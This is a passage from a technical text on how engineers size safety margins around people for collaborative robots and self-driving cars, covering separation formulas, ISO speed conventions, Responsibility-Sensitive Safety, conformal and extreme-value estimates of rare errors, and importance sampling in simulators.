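S = (t_r + t_s) × v_h + t_r × v_r + b + z + C

The table explains the terms for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (t_r + t_s) × v_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 m |
| t_r × v_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 m |
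| b | Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m |
| z | Errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person | 0.10 m |
| C | How far a body part can get past the sensor undetected | Depends on the sensor |

Without C, the total is 0.99 metres, and the person's movement accounts for nearly two-thirds of it. If the person is closer than S, the robot must already be slowing down.

C can more than double the distance covered by the other allowances for measurement and braking. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives values of C for cameras and scanners that monitor a volume of space. A sensor that detects objects 55 mm wide normally detects an arm by the time the elbow passes, so C is 0.39 metres to cover the forearm and hand. If the smallest detectable object is 70 mm wide, the sensor may miss the whole arm, and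 C rises to 0.85 metres. The example distance becomes 1.38 metres with the smaller C and 1.84 metres with the larger. DGUV's own examples, for a fixed zone around everything the robot can reach, range from 0.97 to 1.58 metres.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner field and an outer field around it. The robot works at full speed while the outer field is clear, slows steadily as someone crosses it, and stops when they enter the inner one.

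### How firm the limits are

The figure of 1.6 metres per second is a convention about how people approach machines. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, leaves out running, jumping and falling, and justifies its speeds by long practical experience (ISO, 2024). It also covers only people aged 14 and over. Someone hurrying at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres while the robot in the example reacts and stops, more than the whole 0.99-metre separation. A speed limit that nobody could exceed would have to allow for a sprinter at about 12 metres per second, and the required separation would then be more than 5 metres.

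DGUV reports a test of the standard speeds in which twenty people each completed 40 work cycles beside a virtual robot. The results supported the assumed speeds of 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for hands. But even if nobody had exceeded either speed in those 800 cycles, we could only conclude from the rule of three that people exceed them in less than about 0.4% of cycles, and cycles from the same person aren't independent. Hands may sometimes move much faster, if Busellato and colleagues' top reading of 7.4 metres per second was real.

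The test also showed large differences in how people treat the monitored zone. Cautious people kept extra distance from it, while others were willing to enter it if this delayed them only a little. Entering the zone is harmless as long as the sensor detects them and the robot stops. Getting past the sensor undetected is more serious. In a separate test, 41 of 43 schoolchildren crawled under a zone that began 30 cm above the floor, but only one got under it when it began at 20 cm.

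Engineers can also choose a lower limit on human speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. With the paper's reaction and stopping times, the separation distance is 18 cm shorter than it would be at 1.6 metres per second. The lower limit may be reasonable, but the guarantee then holds only if nobody moves faster.

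The robot's stopping time can be uncertain too. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a walking robot's stopping time depends on its balance control and on where it is in its stride. No certificate covers that time, so the separation distance relies on the longest stop engineers have measured. If the next stop happens under the same conditions as 99 measured stops, it has up to a 1% chance of taking longer than all of them. A "worst case" based on measurements therefore has the same weakness as a conformal radius set by the largest score.

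### What the worst case costs

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, compared a standard separation rule with controllers that predict the person's movement. The standard rule solves the separation formula for the robot's speed. If d is the current distance, a the robot's deceleration and T its reaction time, the highest permitted speed towards the person is

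v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

Here C is a minimum distance that also covers measurement errors. With their settings (v_h = 1.6 m/s, a = 2.5 m/s², T = 0.15 s and C = 0.25 m), the robot may approach at up to 1.4 m/s from 2 m away, 0.56 m/s from 1 m and about 0.01 m/s from 0.5 m. The rule assumes that the person is walking straight at the robot, even if they are standing still or moving away.

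In a simulation of just over four hours, using recorded human movement, the robot completed 41 laps of its task with this rule. It completed 789 laps with the predictive controller that Parma and colleagues favour, but missed 7% of the points it should have passed through. With another controller, it completed 994 laps but missed 37%.

The faster controllers use the person's measured speed and assume that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. Much of their extra productivity comes from no longer assuming that the person might set off towards the robot at any moment. The minimum distance C has to be large enough to cover any error in the constant-acceleration assumption. In a test on a real robot, people sometimes moved towards the arm so fast that the predicted separation fell below C while the arm was still approaching them. The arm then braked or reversed, and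 Parma and colleagues suggest a larger C.

How much a worst-case limit slows a robot depends on how often people come close. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* used protective spheres that grow and shrink with the speed of each robot link, and these added only 11% to production time compared with no safety stops. In a crowd with one person per square metre, a robot that needed a metre of free space around it could hardly move, which is the freezing robot problem again.

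This approach restricts cars much more because they take longer to stop. A car at 49 km/h that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 2.1 seconds to stop, during which a pedestrian can walk 3.4 metres. The car would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. Other cars are even harder to plan around, because one that can accelerate sideways at 7 m/s² could move 3.5 metres in a second, about the width of a lane, and 14 metres in two. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) gives the example of Volvo's City Safety, which uses reachable sets to prevent or soften collisions. This doesn't work at high speed, because the sets become so large that the system would keep intervening. The paper uses data to pick out the part of the reachable set that a driver is likely to use.

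### Dropping only the improbable movements

A learned model can shrink a reachable set without giving a precise probability to every movement. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) uses a predictor to estimate how likely each of a person's next actions is. The software drops actions below a chosen threshold and calculates everywhere the person could reach with the rest, treating them all as equally likely. Whether the predictor gives a left turn 10% or 40% makes no difference if both are above the threshold.

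The reachable set still leaves out a rare action if its probability falls below the threshold. In the earlier example of a person walking towards a goal, the predictor assigned the first step away a probability of 0.49%. With a threshold of 1%, the software would drop that step, and the reachable set would not cover the person turning round. The set expands only after the person has taken one such step, when the estimate rises to 48%.

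The dropped probability also accumulates. If the dropped actions have a combined probability of at most q at each of H steps, Boole's inequality gives

P(violation) ≤ Hq

With q = 0.1% and ten steps, the bound is 1%. But q is the predictor's own estimate of how often people do something rare, which is the number learned models are most likely to get wrong.

Thumm and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide how much of the reachable set to keep. Their system predicts the positions of 13 joints at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds and draws a sphere around each predicted position. They use held-out recordings to size the spheres so that each joint should be outside its sphere at a given moment with probability 10⁻⁴. SARA shield then checks the robot's movement against these spheres instead of the much larger sets derived from a speed limit. The table compares the methods on Human3.6M,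 a dataset of recorded human movement. A "failed prediction" has at least one joint outside its sphere at some moment. The last two columns are statistical upper bounds.

| How the sets are calculated | Median volume | Joint positions outside | Failed predictions | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 2.0 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.29% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, calibrated on the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.046% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
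| Conformal, calibrated on each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gaussian formula, not calibrated | 0.011 m³ | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 18% | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The main version, in the third row, produces sets 7.6 times smaller than those from the speed limit. Joints left its sets 1.6 times as often as intended, perhaps because the calibration and test recordings came from different people. Without calibration, joints were outside the Gaussian regions 68 times as often as the formula implies.

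Before the tests, Thumm and colleagues removed all movements faster than 2.0 metres per second because these break the assumption behind the standard. The comparison therefore can't show how often people exceed the limit, and it leaves out some of the movements that would be hardest for the learned predictor. Even with the fast movements removed, the sets based on the speed limit sometimes failed because the camera measurements of the person's starting position were wrong.

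The bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour is the product of the number of checks per hour, the share of predictions that may fail, and the chance that a failed prediction is dangerous. The system makes 900,000 checks an hour, and up to 1.3% of its predictions may fail, which would allow nearly 12,000 failed predictions an hour. Most are harmless because the person isn't in the robot's way. To estimate how often one would be dangerous, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions 265 billion times in simulation, at random positions within 10 metres of the robot and at random points in its task. Four ended in a contact that the safety check had not prevented, which limits the chance of danger to about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per failed prediction.

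Nearly all of the guarantee therefore comes from the random placement, which assumes that a prediction is no more likely to fail near the robot than elsewhere. But people may reach, lean or flinch more when close to a moving arm. The bound is 5% below the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour for performance level d, the safety rating that collaborative robots commonly need, so even a slight tendency for failures to happen near the robot would raise it above the limit. Thumm and colleagues state that the bound applies to their test distribution and that the rating also requires safeguards such as redundant hardware, which their system lacks. In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it.

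### Assuming that drivers follow rules

Engineers can shrink reachable sets for road vehicles by assuming that drivers obey traffic rules. Matthias Althoff, a co-author of the camera-based system, developed this approach, called set-based prediction, with co-workers at the Technical University of Munich. Their software starts with every movement a vehicle's maximum acceleration allows, then removes those that would break a rule, such as driving backwards, greatly exceeding the speed limit or entering a forbidden lane. The software stops applying a rule to a vehicle, and so enlarges its reachable set, only after it detects that the vehicle is breaking that rule.

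Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned a similar idea into a complete theory of safe driving, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is their interpretation of the duty of care in law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who prepared for every physically possible action could not drive at all, so the theory specifies which actions a careful driver has to expect. It formalises five rules:

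1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if someone else fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, a car travelling at speed v_r behind one travelling at v_f must keep a distance of at least

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

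or zero if the result is negative. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to a_max. The rear car may still be accelerating at a_acc during its response time ρ, and then brakes at no less than a_min.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2 m/s² and a_min = 5 m/s². If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the safe distance is 49 metres. If it might brake at 10 m/s², the distance is 58 metres. If there is no limit on the front car's braking, the distance must allow for it stopping instantly, and rises to 97 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They want regulators to set the parameters, because each value determines what drivers may assume about one another.

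The proof that a car following the rule never hits the one in front works by induction. Before two cars can collide, the distance between them must become unsafe. At that moment the rear car still has exactly enough room to respond, and the rule requires it to brake until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Neither case involves a collision, and the argument repeats from the next safe moment. A car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest result, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the model rules out collisions between cars following one another.

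If every car follows the rules, there are no collisions. If some don't, RSS guarantees only that the self-driving car will not *cause* an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour by test driving would take about a billion hours. They argue that RSS requires far less data because a proof rules out planning errors. Only sensing errors then need to be measured, which they say takes about 100,000 hours of recordings. That calculation excludes accidents caused by other people's mistakes, which can also kill passengers.

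The fifth rule gives some protection against such mistakes. When another car breaks the rules, the self-driving car looks for an evasive manoeuvre, assuming that the other car will carry on as it is. This assumption is a simple prediction about a driver who has just done something unexpected, and it comes with no guarantee.

### Contracts about intentions

Cheng and colleagues also propose rules to solve the problem they found in the motorway data. Engineers would write assume-guarantee contracts instead of learning a tube that drivers stay inside with probability 1 − δ. Such a contract states what a road user guarantees to do as long as others keep to stated assumptions. In their example, road users may not mislead others about their intentions, assuming that nobody misleads them. This would forbid a driver from pretending to let a car merge and then speeding up to hit it. Learned models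 would still predict what drivers normally do, while the contract would rule out the most dangerous departures from it.

This could remove a large part of the reachable set, because a car that has clearly made room would no longer count as a possible attacker. But a robot can measure only movement, so someone has to define "pretended to yield" in terms of movement. A contract might say that after slowing enough to open a gap of a certain length, a driver may not accelerate by more than a certain amount until the other car has merged. A driver who slowed to read a road sign and then sped up would break the contract without meaning to mislead anyone. Cheng and colleagues leave contracts to future work and describe the change as trading one challenge for another.

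### When people break the rules

If the predicted region contains every movement that the rules allow, a person can leave it only by breaking a rule, so

P(violation) ≤ P(someone breaks a rule)

A guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁸ would require the rule to hold in all but one of every 100 million windows. It would still depend on the probability of a rare event, which is now a person breaking the rule instead of leaving the tube.

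Crash statistics suggest that drivers break such rules far more often than that. No cars would collide if everyone followed RSS, so each collision must involve at least one breach of its rules or assumptions. American police recorded about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per 10 seconds of driving in 2024. Even if only a quarter of them were collisions between moving cars, that would mean at least 4 × 10⁻⁸ breaches per 10 seconds. Most breaches probably end without a crash, so the true rate must be much higher.

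Rule-breaking is also likely to cluster in particular places and conditions. Drivers may brake harder than a_max when an animal runs into the road, and several may ignore the same badly placed stop sign. A low average rate of breaches would then not show where the assumption is least reliable, as with confidence tubes.

The best argument for rules is that people can check them. A camera can measure whether a worker moved faster than 1.6 m/s or a car braked harder than 8 m/s². Engineers can count the breaches across all kinds of traffic, without finding thousands of cars in nearly the same situation, and include the count in a safety certificate as statistical evidence. When a car breaks the braking limit, they also know which number to change, whereas the cause may be hard to find when someone leaves a learned tube, because the tube combines so many assumptions.

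Rules also specify in advance who has to do what. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) expresses RSS in a formal logic of obligations and permissions, in which drivers must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively. A regulator can debate whether cars should be required to allow for braking at 8 or 10 m/s², and a court can compare the braking recorded in a crash with the chosen value. Both would find it hard to judge whether a neural network's covariance matrix was reasonable.

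This arrangement works best where someone can enforce the assumptions. ISO 10218-2 covers industrial workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults and public access is restricted. An employer can train those workers, mark the zones and discipline anyone who crawls under a sensor. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that the companion standard for robot manufacturers excludes service robots that interact with the public. On a street, a young child may run out between parked cars without knowing any rule exists. Whether the car can stop then depends on its speed and its distance from the child, regardless of who is legally responsible.

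## Estimating events rarer than any in the data

Conformal prediction cannot give a finite region for δ = 10⁻⁸ with fewer than about 100 million recorded windows, and certifying a region by counting violations takes about three times as many. Engineers can still estimate such a probability by fitting a curve to the largest recorded errors and extending it, which works only if the tail keeps the same form beyond the data. They can also build a simulator, make rare events happen more often in it and correct the estimate for their increased frequency. This works only if simulated people behave like real ones in situations that almost nobody has recorded.

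### Extending the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with values near or beyond the edge of the data, such as a river flow higher than any on record. Its peaks-over-threshold method sets aside ordinary observations and models only how far the largest ones exceed a high threshold u. Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved that, for most familiar distributions, these excesses come closer and closer to a single family of curves as u rises. The family is the generalised Pareto distribution. For a prediction error X, it gives

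P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly the probability falls just above the threshold, and the shape ξ determines what happens further out. If ξ is negative, errors have a hard upper limit at u − σ/ξ. If ξ = 0, the curve becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ), which is the case for Gaussian tails. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law, as researchers have found for drivers' acceleration errors. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares the result to the central limit theorem, because the result holds under weak conditions for many distributions.

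Turning the formula round gives the error that people exceed with probability δ:

x = u + (σ/ξ) × [ (P(X > u)/δ)^ξ − 1 ]

Suppose prediction errors exceed 1 metre in 1% of windows and σ is 0.3 metres. The table shows how far the region must reach for three values of δ.

| Shape ξ | δ = 10⁻⁴ | δ = 10⁻⁶ | δ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.1 m | 2.8 m | 3.2 m |
| 0 | 2.4 m | 3.8 m | 5.1 m |
| 0.1 | 2.8 m | 5.5 m | 9.9 m |
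| 0.2 | 3.3 m | 9.0 m | 23 m |

The four curves differ by little more than a metre at δ = 10⁻⁴, but by a factor of seven at 10⁻⁸. The answer therefore depends mostly on ξ, which is hard to estimate. With k errors above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. In a sample of 10,000 windows, k is 100, so if the true shape is 0, an estimate between −0.2 and 0.2 would be unsurprising. With the scale held fixed, those estimates give a region of 2.4 to 23 metres. A million windows would narrow that range to 4.6 to 5.8 metres. The method is appealing because a million windows is a hundredth of what conformal prediction needs.

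The smaller range is valid only if the curve fits. Lowering the threshold leaves more errors to fit, but the theorem applies less well there. In the earlier two-Gaussian example, rare behaviour outnumbers ordinary behaviour only beyond about 3.5 units, and 10,000 observations would contain about ten deviations that large. If the threshold were low enough to leave a hundred deviations, the fitted curve would mostly describe the tail of ordinary walking.

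Extending the curve also assumes that the largest errors in the data have similar causes to the even larger ones outside it. That is reasonable for a river, where a record flood comes from more of the same rain. On a road, errors between 1 and 2 metres might come from drivers who brake late, and errors beyond 10 metres from drivers who have fallen asleep. Data on the smaller errors would then be of little use for estimating how often the larger ones occur.

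### Extreme conformal prediction

Pasche and colleagues combine this method with conformal prediction. They fit a generalised Pareto curve to the largest calibration scores (the top 5% in their simulations) and use it to calculate a radius when δ is too small for the ordinary ranking method. The radius taken directly from the curve often gave too little coverage with small samples, so they calculate a confidence interval for the radius and use its upper end, U.

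Their proposition shows how to divide the risk. Suppose that U is meant to exceed all but a fraction δ₁ of scores, and that it achieves this with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of calibration set. A new score then stays below U with probability at least

(1 − δ₁) × (1 − α)

Setting both δ₁ and α to δ/2 makes this at least 1 − δ. The argument is sound, but for δ = 10⁻⁸ it requires a confidence limit that is too low for at most one calibration set in 200 million. The usual formulas for such limits are large-sample approximations, and nobody has shown that they remain accurate at that level with realistic amounts of data.

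Pasche and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with δ between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 to 10,000 calibration scores, repeating each test 100 times. With heavy-tailed noise and exact underlying predictions, the version they recommend reached the intended coverage on average in every setting. With predictions from a neural network, it fell slightly short in only one setting, at δ = 10⁻⁵ with 10,000 scores. With Gaussian noise, the regions were wider than necessary.

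The calculation was sometimes unstable. In the worst case, with 1,000 scores and the smallest δ, it failed to produce a limit in 85% of repetitions. The method then had only 50 scores above the threshold from which to estimate a value that one score in 200,000 exceeds. The failures disappeared with 10,000 scores. When the calculation fails, Pasche and colleagues recommend changing the threshold slightly or, if that doesn't help, using a limit obtained by resampling the data.

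They also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern. They trained several models on data from before 1951, calibrated them on the next ten years and tested them on the following 38. The regions met the target for every model at every level, whereas ordinary conformal regions were infinite at the two strictest levels. At δ = 10⁻⁴, however, the test period would be expected to contain only 1.4 days with a flow above the limit. A method whose true rate was twice the target would still have about a one-in-four chance of producing at most one such day.

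The researchers left out the years after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed too much. That is sensible for testing a statistical method, but a robot has to keep working after a similar change in its surroundings.

Coverage is no longer distribution-free, because the theorem about excesses holds only in the limit and gives no definite guarantee for a finite sample. Suppose one person in ten million makes an error of 50 metres. A calibration set of 10,000 paths has a 99.9% chance of containing no such person, in which case it would look just like data from a population without them. But a region for δ = 10⁻⁸ has to reach 50 metres in the first population and might need to reach only 5 in the second. No calculation from the 10,000 paths can show which population they came from. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that finite-sample guarantees beyond the data are impossible without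 further assumptions, and Engelke and colleagues make the same point about extrapolation in general.

### From near misses to crashes

Road-safety researchers use the same curve to estimate crash rates from near misses. They measure each encounter by its time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A crash corresponds to a time of zero. They can fit the curve to the shortest times and estimate how often the time would reach zero, even if the recording contains no crash.

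The data now come from drones, roadside cameras and self-driving cars' own sensors. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes one such study, covering six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) checked a model built on Waymo's sensor data against observed near misses. The model's estimates were reasonably precise overall, but some severe near misses fell outside the confidence intervals. Those are the encounters closest to a crash, where the extrapolation matters most.

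Comparing predictions with recorded crashes is a stronger test. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, did this for five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They used a commercial simulator that models drivers with a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They simulated an hour at each junction five times, fitted a distribution to the near misses and scaled the result up to a year. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, the predictions for all five junctions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the police figures. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, three did. A traditional simulator with fixed driving rules, which they had not calibrated to the junctions, gave zero or invalid predictions for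 all five.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. Each junction had between one and eight recorded crashes in three years, so the intervals were very wide. For a junction with one crash a year, any prediction between 0.21 and 2.92 counted as correct. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five, although with a larger average error (0.83 crashes a year instead of 0.61). The calculation also multiplies by all the hours in a year, although the simulated traffic is from a weekday rush hour.

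The predictions were also unstable. At one junction, separate fits gave an estimate of 1.79 crashes a year and the pooled data gave 0.01, compared with one in the police records. The published parameters for the pooled fit help to explain this. The threshold is 1.4 seconds, the scale 0.40 and the shape −0.28, which puts the end of the tail only 0.03 seconds beyond the point of collision. With a shape of −0.29, the tail would end before that point and the formula would make crashes impossible. With −0.27, it would give about 25 times as many crashes as with −0.28, and five hours of traffic is too little data to distinguish between these values.

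### Making rare events common in a simulator

Engineers can run a simulator as often as their computers allow, but plain repetition is still too slow for very rare events. If a collision has probability p per run, the relative error of an estimate from N runs is about 1/√(Np). Reducing this error to 10% takes 100/p runs, or 10¹⁰ for p = 10⁻⁸. With 10-second runs, that is more than 3,000 years of simulated driving.

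Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous behaviour more often than it occurs and then correcting for it:

1. Engineers choose a model p(x) that gives the probability of everything random in a run, such as what each driver does.
2. They choose a second distribution q(x) that makes dangerous behaviour more common.
3. They simulate N runs drawn from q.
4. They give each run that ends in a collision the weight w = p(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by N.

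For example, suppose a nearby driver swerves in one run out of a million, and 1% of swerves lead to a collision. The true probability is then 10⁻⁸. The engineers make the driver swerve in 10% of runs instead, so each run with a swerve has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. In 100,000 runs there are about 10,000 swerves and 100 collisions, and the estimate is

100 × 10⁻⁵ / 100,000 = 10⁻⁸

Its relative error is about 10%, from 100,000 runs instead of ten billion.

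The saving depends on knowing which events lead to collisions. The other 90,000 runs contain no swerve, and each has a weight of about 1.1. If one of them ended in a collision, it would add 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate, more than a thousand times the total from swerves. If none does, the engineers can conclude only that collisions without a swerve have a probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate of 10⁻⁸ is therefore reliable only if nearly every collision begins with a swerve.

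### The price of a certified bound

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) turns a weighted estimate into a certificate. The method first searches a simulator for starting positions and speeds that lead to failure and draws a region around them. It then starts some runs in that region and samples the rest from the ordinary distribution p. This mixture keeps every weight at or below a known limit W. If 10% of runs come from the dangerous region, W is 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

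Their certificate uses an empirical Bernstein bound, a formula that gives a tighter limit when the observed results vary less. If m is the average weighted result and V its sample variance, the true failure probability is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

m + √(2V ln(2/α)/N) + 7W ln(2/α) / (3(N − 1))

If the search finds the dangerous region accurately, V is small and the last term dominates. The margin then shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N, so ten times as many runs reduce it to a tenth.

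For rare events, that last term is also the main obstacle. In the swerve example with α = 5%, the certified bound after 100,000 runs would be about 10⁻⁴, nearly 10,000 times the estimate. The term falls to 10⁻⁸ only when N reaches about 960 million, roughly three times the number of failure-free runs that the rule of three requires with plain sampling. The bound has to allow for failures outside the region the engineers searched, where importance sampling provides few observations.

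Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on much more common failures. In a simulation of a car braking behind another, the failure probability was about 0.8%, and their bound approached that value faster than the standard bound did. In a simulated quadcopter flight with a failure probability of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. These improvements don't show how the method performs at a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. They also chose the ordinary distributions for convenience, so the percentages are not estimates of how often a car or quadcopter would fail in use.

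### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting, also known as subset simulation, doesn't require engineers to choose q in advance. It treats a rare event as the last in a series of less rare ones, each contained in the one before:

P(collision) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(collision | last stage)

A₁ might be an approach within 3 metres, and A₂ an approach within 2 metres. If each stage has a probability of 0.1 given the previous one, the probability of reaching the eighth stage is 10⁻⁸.

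The software starts with ordinary runs and scores each one by how close it came to a collision. It keeps the most dangerous 10% and uses their lowest score as the threshold for the first stage. It then makes small random changes to the runs it kept. It accepts a new run only if its score meets the threshold, and then with a chance proportional to the run's probability under the model. It again keeps the most dangerous 10% and repeats the process until a stage includes collisions. With 20,000 runs per stage, eight stages take about 160,000 runs.

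The score has to identify which runs are heading for a collision. A score based on distance works poorly when a driver has fallen asleep 100 metres away, because the run looks harmless until late and the software may discard it at the first stage. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from labelled failures instead of asking an expert to write it. The researchers estimated how often a network misread slightly altered images of handwritten digits, a task simple enough to check by plain sampling. Their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of standard subset simulation, which consistently overestimated the failure rate.

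Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that holds even if the engineers choose when to stop after seeing the results of each stage. If each stage's estimate is not too high on average, the overall estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 times the true value. This bound limits only overestimation, so it doesn't turn the estimate into the upper bound on the true probability that a safety certificate needs. Splitting is still useful for estimating a small probability and finding ways in which a system fails.

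### A driving test with importance sampling

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test for self-driving cars based on this principle. The test modifies a model of natural traffic so that the surrounding vehicles perform dangerous manoeuvres more often.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps through a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

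The laps also revealed specific faults. When another car edged into a roundabout at a particular position relative to Autoware's car, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers have since fixed this. At a junction, Autoware stopped for a car that it predicted would drive through a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights. Finding such faults is valuable even if the estimated crash rate is wrong.

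The result doesn't show that the method can measure very rare crashes. Autoware's estimated crash rate was about one every 330 miles in ordinary simulated traffic, which plain sampling could have measured in a reasonable time. A system as safe as a human driver would be a much harder test. The researchers also gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding vehicles, so the test left out failures of its cameras and other sensors.

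They then put a real car with the same software on the Mcity track, surrounded by virtual traffic. The steering and braking in this test are real, but the model still generates the other drivers' behavior.

### A precise estimate of the wrong number

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes the estimated rates as unbiased. That is correct for the simulated traffic, but the error for real traffic has a second part:

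total error ≤ (estimate − simulated rate) + (simulated rate − real rate)

with each difference taken as positive. More runs reduce the first part and have no effect on the second. In the swerve example, the engineers assumed that drivers swerve once in a million windows. If the real rate is once in 10,000, the true collision probability is 10⁻⁶, but the simulation still gives 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of 10%.

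The error can be worse if the simulated people come from the model that the robot uses to predict them. In the two-Gaussian example, simulating the fitted Gaussian with enough samples would give a precise estimate of δ = 10⁻⁸, although people actually leave the region with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. An independent model avoids this circularity, but researchers would probably train it on similar recordings, which contain just as few rare events.

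Engelke and colleagues explain why neural networks are unreliable for estimating events rarer than any in the data. A flexible network makes few assumptions about how the data arise, so its behaviour is arbitrary where there is no data. In weather forecasting, for instance, learned models extrapolate to record-breaking events less well than physics-based models do.

### Do simulated drivers crash like real ones?

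By late 2026, learned simulators could reproduce ordinary traffic and many near misses fairly well, but they did not produce realistic crashes without using crash records. In the Leeds study, the learned simulator's distribution of times to collision was close to that in field data from junctions elsewhere, and much closer than the traditional simulator's. But when Liu, Prato and Markkula counted simulated crashes instead of extrapolating from near misses, the results were useless. Three junctions had no crashes in five simulated hours. The other two had rates equivalent to 1,752 and 47,304 crashes a year, while police records showed fewer than three a year at each.

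They attribute this to the scarcity of crashes in the training data. The simulated drivers also rarely drove faster than 10 metres per second, perhaps because such speeds were rare in the training data. Fast drivers probably matter more for serious crashes than for average traffic, so having too few of them could distort a tail estimate without affecting the usual comparisons.

The Michigan simulator builds on a method that corrects the crash rate directly. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a network on traffic at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor to predict a Gaussian distribution for each vehicle's next movement. The network learns partly by minimising the NLL, so it has the same difficulty with rare behaviour as the predictors in earlier sections. On its own, the network produced far too many crashes.

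Yan and colleagues therefore added a filter. When the network is about to produce a crash, the software lets it happen with a certain probability and otherwise moves the vehicles apart. They start with a guess for that probability, run the simulation and update it:

new probability = old probability × (recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate)

They repeat this until the rates agree, then adjust the probability of each type of crash to match police reports. The final simulated rate was 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ in the records. This agreement is not an independent test, because they tuned the simulator to the recorded rate. The simulator also matched the recorded severity of crashes and the distances between vehicles in near misses. These matches are better evidence because they did not tune the simulator directly to those measures, but the data come from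 a single roundabout.

Liu, Wang and colleagues report a similar agreement for simulated Mcity, with 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records. They present it as confirmation that the simulation is realistic, but if they tuned the rate in the same way, it confirms only that the tuning worked. Even if the overall rate matched without tuning, the simulation could still be wrong about how drivers behave in the last seconds before a crash, and a self-driving car's chance of avoiding the crash depends on that behavior.

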